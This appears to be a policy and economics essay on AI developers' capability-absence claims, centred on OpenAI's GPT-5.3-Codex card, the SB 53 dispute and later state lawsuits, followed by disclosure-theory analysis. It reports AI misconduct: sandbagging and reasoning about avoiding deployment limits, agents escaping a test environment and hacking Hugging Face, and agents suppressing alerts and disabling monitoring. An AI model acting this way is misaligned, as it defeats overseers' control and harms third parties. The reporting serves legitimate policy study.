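OpenAI explained why near the end of the card. A model that is good at cyberattacks could steal a copy of itself or sabotage research only if it was inclined to and could work alone for a long time. OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had the inclination or the autonomy. It added that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks.

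OpenAI therefore treated two uncertain abilities in opposite ways. It took precautions on cybersecurity because it could not rule out High capability, but it took none of the precautions that depended on long-range autonomy because it had no firm evidence of that ability. Without a robust test, it would have struggled to rule out autonomy as well. But there is a reasonable case for requiring some positive sign of an ability before taking precautions, since a developer that assumed every untested ability was present would have to apply every safeguard to every model. Even on cybersecurity, OpenAI took precautions only after the model had passed three tests.

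The card does contain some evidence of autonomy. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks and find new results after at least 50 million tokens and "tens of hours of analysis", though OpenAI did not report how much CAISI's experts guided the model during those hours. OpenAI also wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

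Other results support OpenAI's position. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out attacks in several stages. In Irregular's other tests, the model sometimes stopped before solving a challenge, often because it gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. The testers then had to prompt it to continue, so it was not yet working independently.

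Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, which is a reason to distrust negative results in general. In some cases the model reasoned explicitly about avoiding limits on its deployment. Apollo warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on inability. But Apollo's sabotage tests used short tasks, so they did not measure long-range autonomy.

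A literal reading of "no evidence" is hard to reconcile with CAISI's result. OpenAI could reply that stealing a copy of itself would be harder for a model than looking for software bugs with experts nearby. The published results would not have justified a confident claim either way.

### The allegation under SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required the missing safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and bans misleading statements about whether they do. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

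OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. In the card, it said it had "recently realized" that readers might think a High cybersecurity rating alone required the safeguards for internal use. It had meant to require them only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before releasing the model. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But leading a benchmark shows only that a model outperforms its rivals, all of which may fall short of the autonomy the framework refers to.

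OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy matters only on OpenAI's reading. On that reading, OpenAI complied only if the claim was true, or perhaps if it had good reason to think so. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed the safeguards whether or not the model was autonomous. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it had them, because it admitted in the card that it reviewed internal use only after the fact and that this would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment.

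SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could help OpenAI on either reading. A company can sincerely misunderstand a document, and a mistake is easier to call reasonable when the text is unclear. But OpenAI wrote the text, and it published its interpretation only when it released the model that the interpretation exempted. No court has yet decided whether to treat ambiguous safety frameworks as the FTC treats ambiguous advertising. If courts did, a developer could not escape a commitment by pointing to its own poor drafting.

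The claim about autonomy also became stronger as people repeated it. OpenAI wrote in February that it did not yet have evidence of the ability. Days later, its spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. By July, the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, was saying that OpenAI had claimed the model "lacked" the ability. Proof that the model was autonomous would refute Johnston's version but not necessarily the first two.

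California's attorney general would not confirm or deny that he was investigating the allegation.

### What July 2026 changed

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics connected the incident to the February dispute. Johnston said the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were.

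OpenAI largely accepted that the attack had shown a new level of independence. It called the attack evidence that capable agents (models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps) could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

The attack does not show that OpenAI's February claim was false, because neither of the two models was GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had five months to develop more capable models, so autonomous behaviour in July was fairly likely whether or not the February model could act autonomously. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of such behaviour by July was 90 per cent if GPT-5.3-Codex was already autonomous and 70 per cent if it was not. A reader who began at even odds should then raise the probability that it was autonomous from 50 to about 56 per cent.

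Johnston's question is stronger than an argument about February. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and by its own interpretation, a High model with long-range autonomy needs the extra safeguards. If Sol had that autonomy, OpenAI needed those safeguards in July even if its February claim was correct. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

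Some experts also thought the July models had reached Critical, the level above High. OpenAI's definition covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help. Johnston thought the incident fitted a plain reading of that definition, but he told Nolan that it mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used in the attack might not qualify. Because Sol took part in the attack, the incident is much better evidence about Sol's rating than about GPT-5.3-Codex's. But a more capable model was also involved, and investigators would need to separate what each did.

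To find out whether the February claim was false, someone would have to study GPT-5.3-Codex itself.

| Finding | What it would show about the February claim |
|---|---|
| Other models later work alone for days | Very little |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, with unchanged parameters and the tools of February 2026, completes long projects alone | The model already had the ability, if the projects meet an agreed definition of long-range autonomy |
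| GPT-5.3-Codex does so only with tools built later | The model already had the ability if "the model" means its parameters, but not if the claim covered only the tools of the time |
| OpenAI's records show a long, independent run before 5 February | OpenAI had evidence that it said it did not have |
| The July models score no better than GPT-5.3-Codex on the proxy tests | The proxies were probably too weak to support the claim, even if it was true |

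OpenAI could check its method by giving the July models the proxy tests from February. If the results pointed to long-range autonomy, the tests would have some power to detect it, and GPT-5.3-Codex's negative result would be stronger evidence. If the results were negative, the February result would be weak evidence. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which complicates the check. The attack lasted about two and a half days, but each agent may have worked for a much shorter time, and a group can persist in a project that no single member could finish.

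None of these findings would settle the matter without a definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust threshold for this, so nobody can say how many hours of work would count, on what kind of task, or with how much human help. Because the term is undefined, OpenAI would probably find the claim easy to defend in court, and readers learned little from it.

### The states go to court

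Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of "falsely assuring users it was safe" while ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that a bipartisan group of eight states filed similar suits in October, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. These cases concern what a chatbot says to its users, and an assurance of safety is much broader than a claim that a model lacks a defined capability.

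The July attack led to a separate set of investigations. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI's records of the intrusion. Fifteen states also jointly demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California served its own subpoena at the end of September and, on 16 November, became the first state to sue over the cyberattacks.

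California makes two claims. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, through the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law. But it seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports, not the $1 million available under SB 53.

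The smaller figure can still add up to a large total. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted misleading communications one by one. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state also doesn't have to prove that a statement concerned catastrophic risk. OpenAI would probably have disputed that point, because the attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires.

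California mainly accuses OpenAI of knowing its models were dangerous and misleading people about its precautions, which is almost the reverse of falsely claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The California Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, then for weeks missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

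A false claim about precautions is usually easier to prove than a false claim that a model lacks a capability. Company records can show whether anyone was watching the agents on a given weekend, but the state would need experts and new tests to show what a model could do in February. The public nuisance claim is even simpler in this respect, because it concerns OpenAI's conduct and doesn't require a false statement.

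California also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But disclosure could also help OpenAI's defence. OpenAI stated in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its internal monitoring could not prevent harm, so it can argue that anyone who read its technical reports knew the limits. The state would reply that far more people saw the broader promises of oversight.

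OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The attorney general accuses the company of stonewalling. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case in mid-November.

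The suit could still produce evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI began monitoring its internal models about five months before it published the card, and the monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools. If the court lets California examine the monitoring records to test the promises about monitoring, the records may also show how long GPT-5.3-Codex worked without human help.

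## What does disclosure theory say about claims that cannot be proved?

Readers of OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy had to decide how much to trust it, knowing that the company saw more evidence than it published and would gain if people thought the model was safe. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly in markets where the seller knows more than the buyer. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, a seller cannot profit by keeping quiet, because buyers will assume the worst. Most of those conditions do not hold for claims that a model lacks a capability.

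### Why sellers reveal bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explained the result with boxes of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a closed box, but the buyers do not. The seller may keep quiet or be vague, but may not lie. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold 10, 40 or 100 apples, and buyers pay $1 for each apple they expect to find.

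1. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect the average, 50 apples, and pay $50. A seller with 100 apples would do better to open the box and collect $100.
2. Buyers can work this out, so they conclude that a silent seller has 10 or 40 apples, and they offer $25. The seller with 40 apples was happy to keep quiet for $50, but now opens the box too.
3. Only the seller with 10 apples still gains nothing by opening the box, so buyers pay a silent seller $10.

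Economists call this process unraveling. It also prevents sellers from hiding quality behind vague statements. A buyer who hears that a box contains "at least six" apples should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Grossman's general proof has the same form. If two sellers with goods of different quality made the same statement, buyers would pay something between the two values. The better seller could then earn more by proving its exact quality, so the two would not keep making the same statement.

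Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data on a product and chooses which to show. The buyer considers what the salesman may have left out before deciding how much to buy. If the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. In another possible outcome, the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman never bothers to make a useful one. Milgrom set this outcome aside because he thought it unreasonable for a buyer to ignore precise information. Ignoring a vague claim that nobody can check is more reasonable.

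### Which conditions an absence claim breaks

| Condition for unraveling | Box of apples | Absence claim |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows the truth | The seller has counted the apples | The developer's tests may have missed the capability |
| Buyers know that the seller knows | Buyers know that the seller has counted | Outsiders often cannot tell which tests the developer ran or how hard it tried |
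| The seller can prove good news cheaply | The seller opens the box | A demonstration can prove that a capability is present, but no test can prove that it is absent |
| The seller cannot get away with lying | Buyers count the apples and return a short box | Years may pass before anyone discovers that the claim was false |
| Buyers know what to ask | They ask for the number of apples | A model could have many dangerous capabilities, including some that nobody has thought of |

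The lack of proof is especially damaging because it affects only good news. Unraveling begins when the seller with the best product proves its quality, but a developer with a harmless model cannot prove that it is harmless. A developer that has found a dangerous capability could easily prove it but has the least reason to. Harmless and dangerous models may therefore come with the same assurances. Grossman calls this outcome the "lemons problem", after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. If good sellers cannot distinguish themselves from bad ones, all of them get the same price.

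Grossman limited his result to statements that a third party can check. A doctor might claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could verify this, partly because "best" is too vague. "No meaningful uplift" has the same problem. He also pointed out that a house can have so many possible defects that certifying the absence of each one would be expensive. A law that makes sellers report known defects is cheaper. A similar duty for AI developers would cover the capabilities they had found, but not the ones their tests had missed.

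Where sellers cannot prove quality, Grossman suggested that they could offer a warranty against an event that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. A full warranty covers the buyer's whole loss, so the buyer no longer needs to know the quality. Offering anything less suggests that the seller has something to hide. A developer could likewise promise to pay for the damage if anyone used its model to attack a network. But Grossman's basic proof assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas attackers would be trying to cause the damage. The damage could also exceed what the developer could pay. Grossman was surprised that warranties were not more common, since he could buy insurance against theft but not from the company that sold burglar alarms.

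Even sellers who can prove their quality do not always do so. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on healthcare, education and finance, lists why unraveling fails as one of the subject's three main theoretical questions.

### How much a null result tells the audience

A developer cannot prove that a capability is absent, but it may be able to prove that a test did not find it. The value of that result depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if it were present. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

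Suppose that the audience initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a capability. The test never gives a false positive, and it finds a capability that is present with probability d. After a null result, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model has the capability anyway:

P(present | null result) = 0.3(1 − d) / [0.3(1 − d) + 0.7]

| Detection power (d) | Chance of a null result | Probability that the capability is present after a null result |
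|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 85% | 18% |
| 90% | 73% | 4% |

Imagine 100 such models, of which 30 have the capability. The weaker test catches 15 of the 30 and clears 85 models, so 15 of the cleared models are dangerous. The stronger test catches 27 and clears 73, of which 3 are dangerous. A developer that wants a clean result is more likely to get one from the weaker test.

If the audience knows how strong the test is, that advantage disappears on average. The weaker test has an 85 per cent chance of lowering the audience's estimate to about 18 per cent and a 15 per cent chance of raising it to 100 per cent. The average is 30 per cent, the same as the audience's original estimate, and the stronger test gives the same average. A developer whose sales fall in proportion to the perceived danger would have no reason to prefer either test.

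If the audience cannot observe detection power and assumes it is 90 per cent, a developer gets the same credit for a null result from the weaker test as from the stronger one, and the weaker test produces a null result 85 times in 100 instead of 73. The audience's average estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous falls to 18.5 per cent, although the true figure is still 30 per cent. The audience would expect three or four of the 85 cleared models to be dangerous, when 15 are. Yet the developer could truthfully write of each cleared model that it did not show the capability in the developer's tests.

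The example leaves out some reasons to test well. A developer that finds a capability can add safeguards, and its staff may not want to release something that could kill people. It also leaves out the cost of strong tests, which is a reason to test less thoroughly.

### Silence from a developer that may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, a manager may or may not receive information, and investors cannot see whether he has. A manager who has information either publishes it or keeps quiet, and investors then set the share price. A manager who has no information cannot prove that he has none.

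In this model, managers publish news above a threshold and withhold anything worse. Unraveling stops partway because investors cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news, so they treat silence as a bad sign but not as proof of the worst possible news.

How strongly a developer's silence suggests that its model has a dangerous capability depends on how many developers are likely to have tested for it. Suppose that 30 of 100 developers have a model with the capability, and that a perfect test exists whose results they can prove. If 80 developers ran the test, 24 would find the capability and keep quiet, while 56 would disclose that their models lacked it. The 20 that had not tested would also be silent, and six of them would have the capability without knowing it. The audience should therefore think that a silent developer's model has the capability with probability 30/44, or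 68 per cent. If only one developer in seven ran the test, the probability would be 33 per cent, barely above the original 30. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, only one developer in seven had a human uplift trial, so the other developers' silence was weak evidence about whether their models had the capability.

Dye's result requires only that the audience be unsure what the sender knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* treats this doubt as the central problem in judging a witness or a seller, and finds that unraveling fails when the doubt is present. A claim that a model lacks a capability creates the same doubt even when the developer publishes something, because a developer that ran a weak test knows little more than one that ran none.

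### The decision to test

In Dye's model, the manager receives information by chance, whereas AI developers choose whether to look for it. A law that makes them publish what they find can affect that choice. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) studies a seller that can test its product before offering it to consumers. The seller decides whether to test, then whether to disclose the results, and consumers decide what to pay. Paradoxically, the seller will avoid both testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory.

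When disclosure is voluntary and testing is cheap, a silent seller cannot prove that it never tested. Consumers suspect that it is hiding a result, so the seller tests and publishes to avoid suspicion. If the law requires sellers to publish every result they have, consumers can infer that a silent seller has not tested, and they treat its product as average. In the example above, a silent developer's model would keep its 30 per cent rating. Testing could raise or lower that rating but would leave it at 30 per cent on average, so the developer might choose not to test if testing had even a small cost or if it disliked risk.

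This argument assumes that consumers trust sellers to obey the duty, and that the duty requires sellers to disclose test results but not to run tests. Under SB 53, large developers must address the risk, but they could use weak tests to assess it. The EU's requirement that evaluations reflect the state of the art is closer to the policy this theory supports, because it covers the quality of the test as well as the disclosure of its result.

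Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) considers sellers that face different costs of investigating their goods. Each seller knows its own cost and decides whether to investigate and, if disclosure is voluntary, whether to tell the buyer what it found. Sellers that find bad news can stay silent, because buyers cannot tell them apart from sellers that found it too expensive to investigate. Since a seller can profit from good news and hide bad news, voluntary disclosure tends to make sellers investigate more than is socially worthwhile. A duty to disclose removes this excess.

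Shavell's conclusion applies less well to dangerous capabilities. In an ordinary sale, the buyer benefits from the information and will pay for it, so the seller has a good reason to investigate when the information is useful. But most of the people a biological attack would kill are not the chatbot's customers, so its price does not reflect what they would pay to avoid the attack. A disclosure duty that reduced testing might therefore prevent tests worth running.

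In *Disclosure of Product Quality under Imperfect Information*, a working paper from the FTC's economics bureau, Golding (1982) also found that firms withhold results below a certain level and often test more than is socially optimal. He concluded that compulsory testing could make society better or worse off. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017) added the possibility that a regulator catches and fines a firm for withholding results. In their model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting.

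### The choice of test

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller that does not know what its asset is worth and privately chooses among tests of different quality. The test may give a result that the seller can prove, or nothing usable. The seller discloses the result or claims to have none, and competing investors then pay what they expect the asset to be worth.

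They found that the seller picks the test for which investors would pay the least when the seller discloses nothing, which tends to be a more accurate and reliable test. Suppose that investors expect the seller to use test A, but test B is better at identifying good assets. If the seller switches to test B and discloses the good results, the assets it stays silent about are worth less on average. Investors don't know about the switch, so they still pay the higher price for those assets. The seller therefore gains by switching unless it already uses the test that leads to the lowest price when it stays silent.

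Sellers in DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz's model prefer strong tests, whereas the developer in the earlier example preferred a weak one. In the model, a seller that discloses a result also reveals which test produced it, so a good result from a weak test earns little credit. In the example, the audience sees the clean result but not the strength of the test. A system card may name an evaluation without giving readers enough information to judge whether it would have found the capability.

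Unraveling can be incomplete even when sellers rarely have an innocent reason to stay silent. In a 2018 draft of their paper, DeMarzo and colleagues consider an asset that is equally likely to be good or bad and a noisy test that gives no usable result 2 per cent of the time. If the seller stays silent, investors lower the probability that the asset is good from 50 to 19.4 per cent, but not to zero, because the test may have failed.

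The draft also shows why sellers choose tests that are too easy. A seller needs only a simple pass/fail test with a low bar to distinguish its asset from those of silent sellers, and gains nothing on average from more detail about assets that would pass anyway. By analogy, a developer might certify that its model cannot give expert-level help with weapons and avoid measuring how close it comes. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make prices more accurate by setting a higher minimum standard.

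By contrast, sellers that already have private good news about their product choose harder tests to set themselves apart. Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, likewise find that passing a tough public test greatly improves consumers' opinion of a product. A developer confident that its model was harmless could benefit from hiring the most demanding testers available, provided that readers could tell they were demanding.

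The audience's standard of proof also affects which investigation a party runs. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result honestly to a judge. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, knows how the investigation works, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By designing an investigation whose incriminating results just meet that standard, the prosecutor can win convictions in 60 per cent of cases.

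A developer could do the same with a regulator that allows a release whenever the probability of a dangerous capability is 20 per cent or less. If the initial probability is 30 per cent, the developer would need a test with only about 42 per cent detection power, and the model would pass 87.5 per cent of the time. If the regulator's limit were 5 per cent, the test would need about 88 per cent power. If the regulator could see how strong the test was, the developer could not mislead it, but would still have no reason to exceed its standard.

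### Could a sceptical audience solve the problem?

One objection to the inference example is that readers need not assume 90 per cent detection power. They can work out that developers prefer weak tests and discount null results accordingly. If every developer used the test with 50 per cent power and readers assumed as much, they would correctly put the probability that the model has the capability at 18 per cent after a null result.

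This scepticism protects readers from being misled, but it doesn't encourage better tests. If a developer switched to the stronger test, readers would still assume 50 per cent power, and its chance of a clean result would fall from 85 to 73 per cent. If developers could use even weaker tests without anyone noticing, readers would have to allow for that too. Eventually they would learn nothing from null results, and their estimate of the probability that a model has the dangerous capability would stay at 30 per cent. A customer that accepted only models with a probability below 20 per cent would then reject all 100 models in the example, including the 70 harmless ones.

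Assuming that a test is worthless is also different from assuming that a model is dangerous. Grossman's buyers can assume that a silent seller's box is empty because the seller knows how many apples it holds. A developer with a weak test may not know what its model can do, so its failure to prove safety is not proof of danger. A reader who assumes that the test was worthless should return to the original estimate of 30 per cent rather than raise it to 100.

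The objection succeeds if developers can prove how strong their tests are. A developer with a 90 per cent test would then reveal its strength to avoid the sceptical assumption. Developers with 80 per cent tests would follow, and so on down, until readers could fairly assume that anyone who kept quiet about its methods had a weak test. Unraveling would work on the strength of the test even though it cannot work on the absence of the capability. For that to happen, outsiders would have to be able to verify three things:

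- how the developer ran the test, including the model version, the number of attempts, the tools and token budget, and any fine-tuning;
- how often a test run that way finds the capability in models that have it;
- whether the developer reported every relevant test.

Developers could easily publish most details of how they ran a test, though some might help attackers. Readers could not work out the test's detection power from those details alone. They may know that a model made 60 attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens and still not know whether the test had a 50 or 90 per cent chance of finding the capability. Neither OpenAI nor its readers could say how often its proxies for long-range autonomy would detect that ability. A developer that does not know its test's detection power cannot disclose it, so unraveling cannot start.

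Complete reporting matters because a single positive result can outweigh any number of null ones. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. That buyer knows how many items exist, whereas a reader of a system card that describes four evaluations with null results usually cannot tell whether the developer ran four or ten.

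People who hear the claim second-hand also need to be sceptical of it. A specialist may notice that a developer did not report the token budget for its test and discount the result, but someone who sees only a shortened version of the claim may not know that there was a test.

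## Can the threat of liability make claims vaguer?

Readers usually cannot see how well a developer tested its model, so a careless developer can deny a dangerous capability in the same words as a careful one. A penalty for false claims could help readers tell the two apart, because the careless developer is more likely to be wrong and so risks more by making a definite claim. But the penalty also gives both developers a reason to make claims too vague to be proven false.

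### Two ways to word a null result

The numbers in the following example are invented. They illustrate the logic and do not estimate how real developers behave.

Suppose that a developer's test has found no dangerous capability. The developer can publish a flat denial, which is worth 10 to it in sales and avoided delays, or a hedged claim, which is worth 6 because it reassures fewer people. If the model has the capability after all, someone discovers this half the time, and a developer that made a flat denial then pays a penalty, L. A hedged claim is so elastic that it brings the penalty only a tenth as often. If q is the chance that the model has the capability despite the null result, the developer can expect to earn:

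- 10 − 0.5qL from a flat denial;
- 6 − 0.05qL from a hedged claim.

A developer does better by hedging when 0.45qL is more than 4. In the earlier example of 100 models, q was about 17.6 per cent after a test with 50 per cent detection power and about 4.1 per cent after a test with 90 per cent. A careless developer, which runs the weaker test, therefore switches to hedging once the penalty L exceeds about 50. A careful developer, which runs the stronger test, switches once L exceeds about 216.

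| Penalty | Careless: flat denial | Careless: hedged claim | Careful: flat denial | Careful: hedged claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 9.6 | 6.0 | Both make flat denials |
| 100 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 5.8 | Only the careful developer makes a flat denial |
| 300 | −16.5 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 | Both hedge |

At a penalty of 100, a reader who sees a flat denial can infer that the developer tested carefully, even without knowing anything about the test. At 20 or 300, the reader can't tell from the wording how carefully the developer tested. The penalty of 300 also makes the careful developer give up a denial that would have been true 96 times in 100.

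Even the careless developer keeps its flat denial until the penalty is about five times what the denial is worth. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so on these numbers it would lead developers to reword only denials worth less than about $200,000. A denial that lets a large company release its main product on time is probably worth far more. Investor lawsuits and lost reputation could add to the harm a false claim does to the developer, but the fine for a single violation probably belongs in the first row of the table.

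The thresholds also depend on how well hedging protects the developer. If courts punished a misleading hedged claim half as often as a flat denial, instead of a tenth as often, the careless developer would start hedging only when the penalty reached about 91, and the careful one only at about 389. The FTC's rule that a company is responsible for any misleading reading that reasonable customers might adopt makes hedging less protective.

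All of this assumes that a developer knows how good its test was. A careless developer that thinks it was careful will keep making flat denials until the penalty reaches 216, and readers will wrongly trust it.

### When readers draw conclusions from the wording

The example fixes the value of each claim at 10 or 6, but readers would change those values as they learned what the wording meant. If only careful developers make flat denials, a flat denial becomes more reassuring and a hedged claim less so. If this widened the gap in value from 4 to 6, the careless developer would switch at about 76 instead of 50, and the careful one at about 324.

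The change in behaviour therefore becomes gradual. When the penalty is just above 50, some careless developers start to hedge. Each one who hedges makes the remaining flat denials more believable and more valuable, until the other careless developers prefer to keep theirs. They all hedge only when the penalty is above 76.

Readers' expectations can also produce the opposite result. If everyone hedges, readers may treat an unexpected flat denial as a sign of recklessness. If this cuts the gap in value to 1, the careful developer hedges at any penalty above about 54. At a penalty of 100, the same law can therefore lead either to careful developers making flat denials that readers believe, or to nobody making them because readers would not believe them.

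*Prohibitions on False and Unsubstantiated Claims* (Corts 2013) studies a similar problem, in which firms can claim high quality without having tested for it. A 2009 draft of the paper shows that without penalties, every firm would claim high quality, so buyers would learn nothing from the claims. Suitable penalties can make the claims informative. But whatever the penalties, it is also possible that no firm claims high quality and buyers ignore what firms say.

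### Excusing the careful developer

In the example, large penalties make both developers hedge because a developer is penalized for any false claim, however carefully it tested. Under a fault standard, a court excuses a developer whose testing was reasonable. SB 53 applies this kind of standard by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith.

If courts judge testing accurately, the careful developer never pays a penalty, so it can make a flat denial and earn the full 10 however large the penalty is. The careless developer still switches to hedging when the penalty reaches about 50, so readers can tell the two apart by their wording at any penalty above that.

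Courts make mistakes, however. Suppose they wrongly blame one careful developer in five and wrongly excuse half of the careless ones, regardless of wording. The careless developer then hedges when the penalty is above about 100, and the careful one when it is above about 1,080. Wording is still informative over a much wider range of penalties than under strict liability. But if courts blamed careful and careless developers equally often, say half the time, the thresholds would be about 100 and 430, and the fault standard would have the same effect as halving the penalty.

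One reason courts may misjudge careful developers is that they only see the claims that turned out to be false. If careful and careless developers each tested 100 models, and the careless ones cleared 15 dangerous models while the careful ones cleared 3, a judge who assumed that every false claim came from careless testing would be right five times in six. But that judge would rule against every careful developer who came to court, so the fault standard would not protect any of them.

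Ganuza, Gomez and Penalva (2022), in *Biased Financial Advisers, Regulation, and Transparency*, also treat judicial error as the main drawback of using courts to keep advisers honest. They find that this drawback is smaller when investors are more sophisticated and advice is more transparent. A developer that records its prompts, token budgets and attempts at fine-tuning would make a court's job easier in the same way.

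### Where the published theories disagree

Some economists also conclude that a penalty can be too high. Corts (2014), in *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising*, considers firms that know how likely their product is to be good but must pay to find out for certain. He shows that society may be better off if a confident firm makes a "speculative claim" without paying for the test. In that case, a regulator should limit the penalty and accept that some claims will be false. In the example above, the careful developer's denials are speculative, since 3 of every 73 are wrong. A penalty high enough to prevent those 3 would also prevent 70 true ones. But a false denial about biological weapons could do far more damage than a false advertisement, so the tolerable number of errors may be much smaller.

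*Misleading Labeling and Product Quality* (Lee, 2022) concludes that if the law punishes every label that misleads a reasonable consumer, sellers use positive labels too rarely, because a short positive label inevitably leads some buyers to expect too much. Under such a rule, sellers also put too little effort into quality, because they cannot easily tell buyers about it. A flat denial that a model has a dangerous capability is such a label, and a developer that no longer dared to use one would have less reason to make its model safe.

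Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann note that people can use vague messages to make bad news look better without telling the outright lies that "may invite litigation". Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), in *Lie Detection*, analyse an interview method based on the observation that truthful people give precise details, while liars sometimes stay vague to avoid exposure. Both ideas fit the middle row of the table, in which the developer with the weaker case hedges.

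*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives a reason to expect liability to make claims more precise. In its theory, the speaker knows the truth, wants the audience to think better of it than it deserves, and faces a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Nearly every speaker exaggerates, and the audience expects this and discounts the claims. Speakers whose true position is near the top run out of stronger claims to make, so they all make the strongest one. In the case of AI, every developer whose model gives little or no uplift would say "none", and a developer whose model gives moderate uplift might say "slight". If the penalty for lying becomes very large, most speakers come close to telling the exact truth.

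Kartik also allows speakers to be vague without penalty, as long as the truth lies within the range they state. In the outcomes he constructs, they have no reason to be vague, because the audience assumes the worst value in the range. Readers would take a claim of "none to moderate uplift" as an admission of moderate uplift, so the developer might as well be exact. But this reasoning requires a speaker that knows the truth. A developer with a null result does not know it, so a hedged claim may be the most accurate thing it can publish, and readers who assumed the worst would often be wrong.

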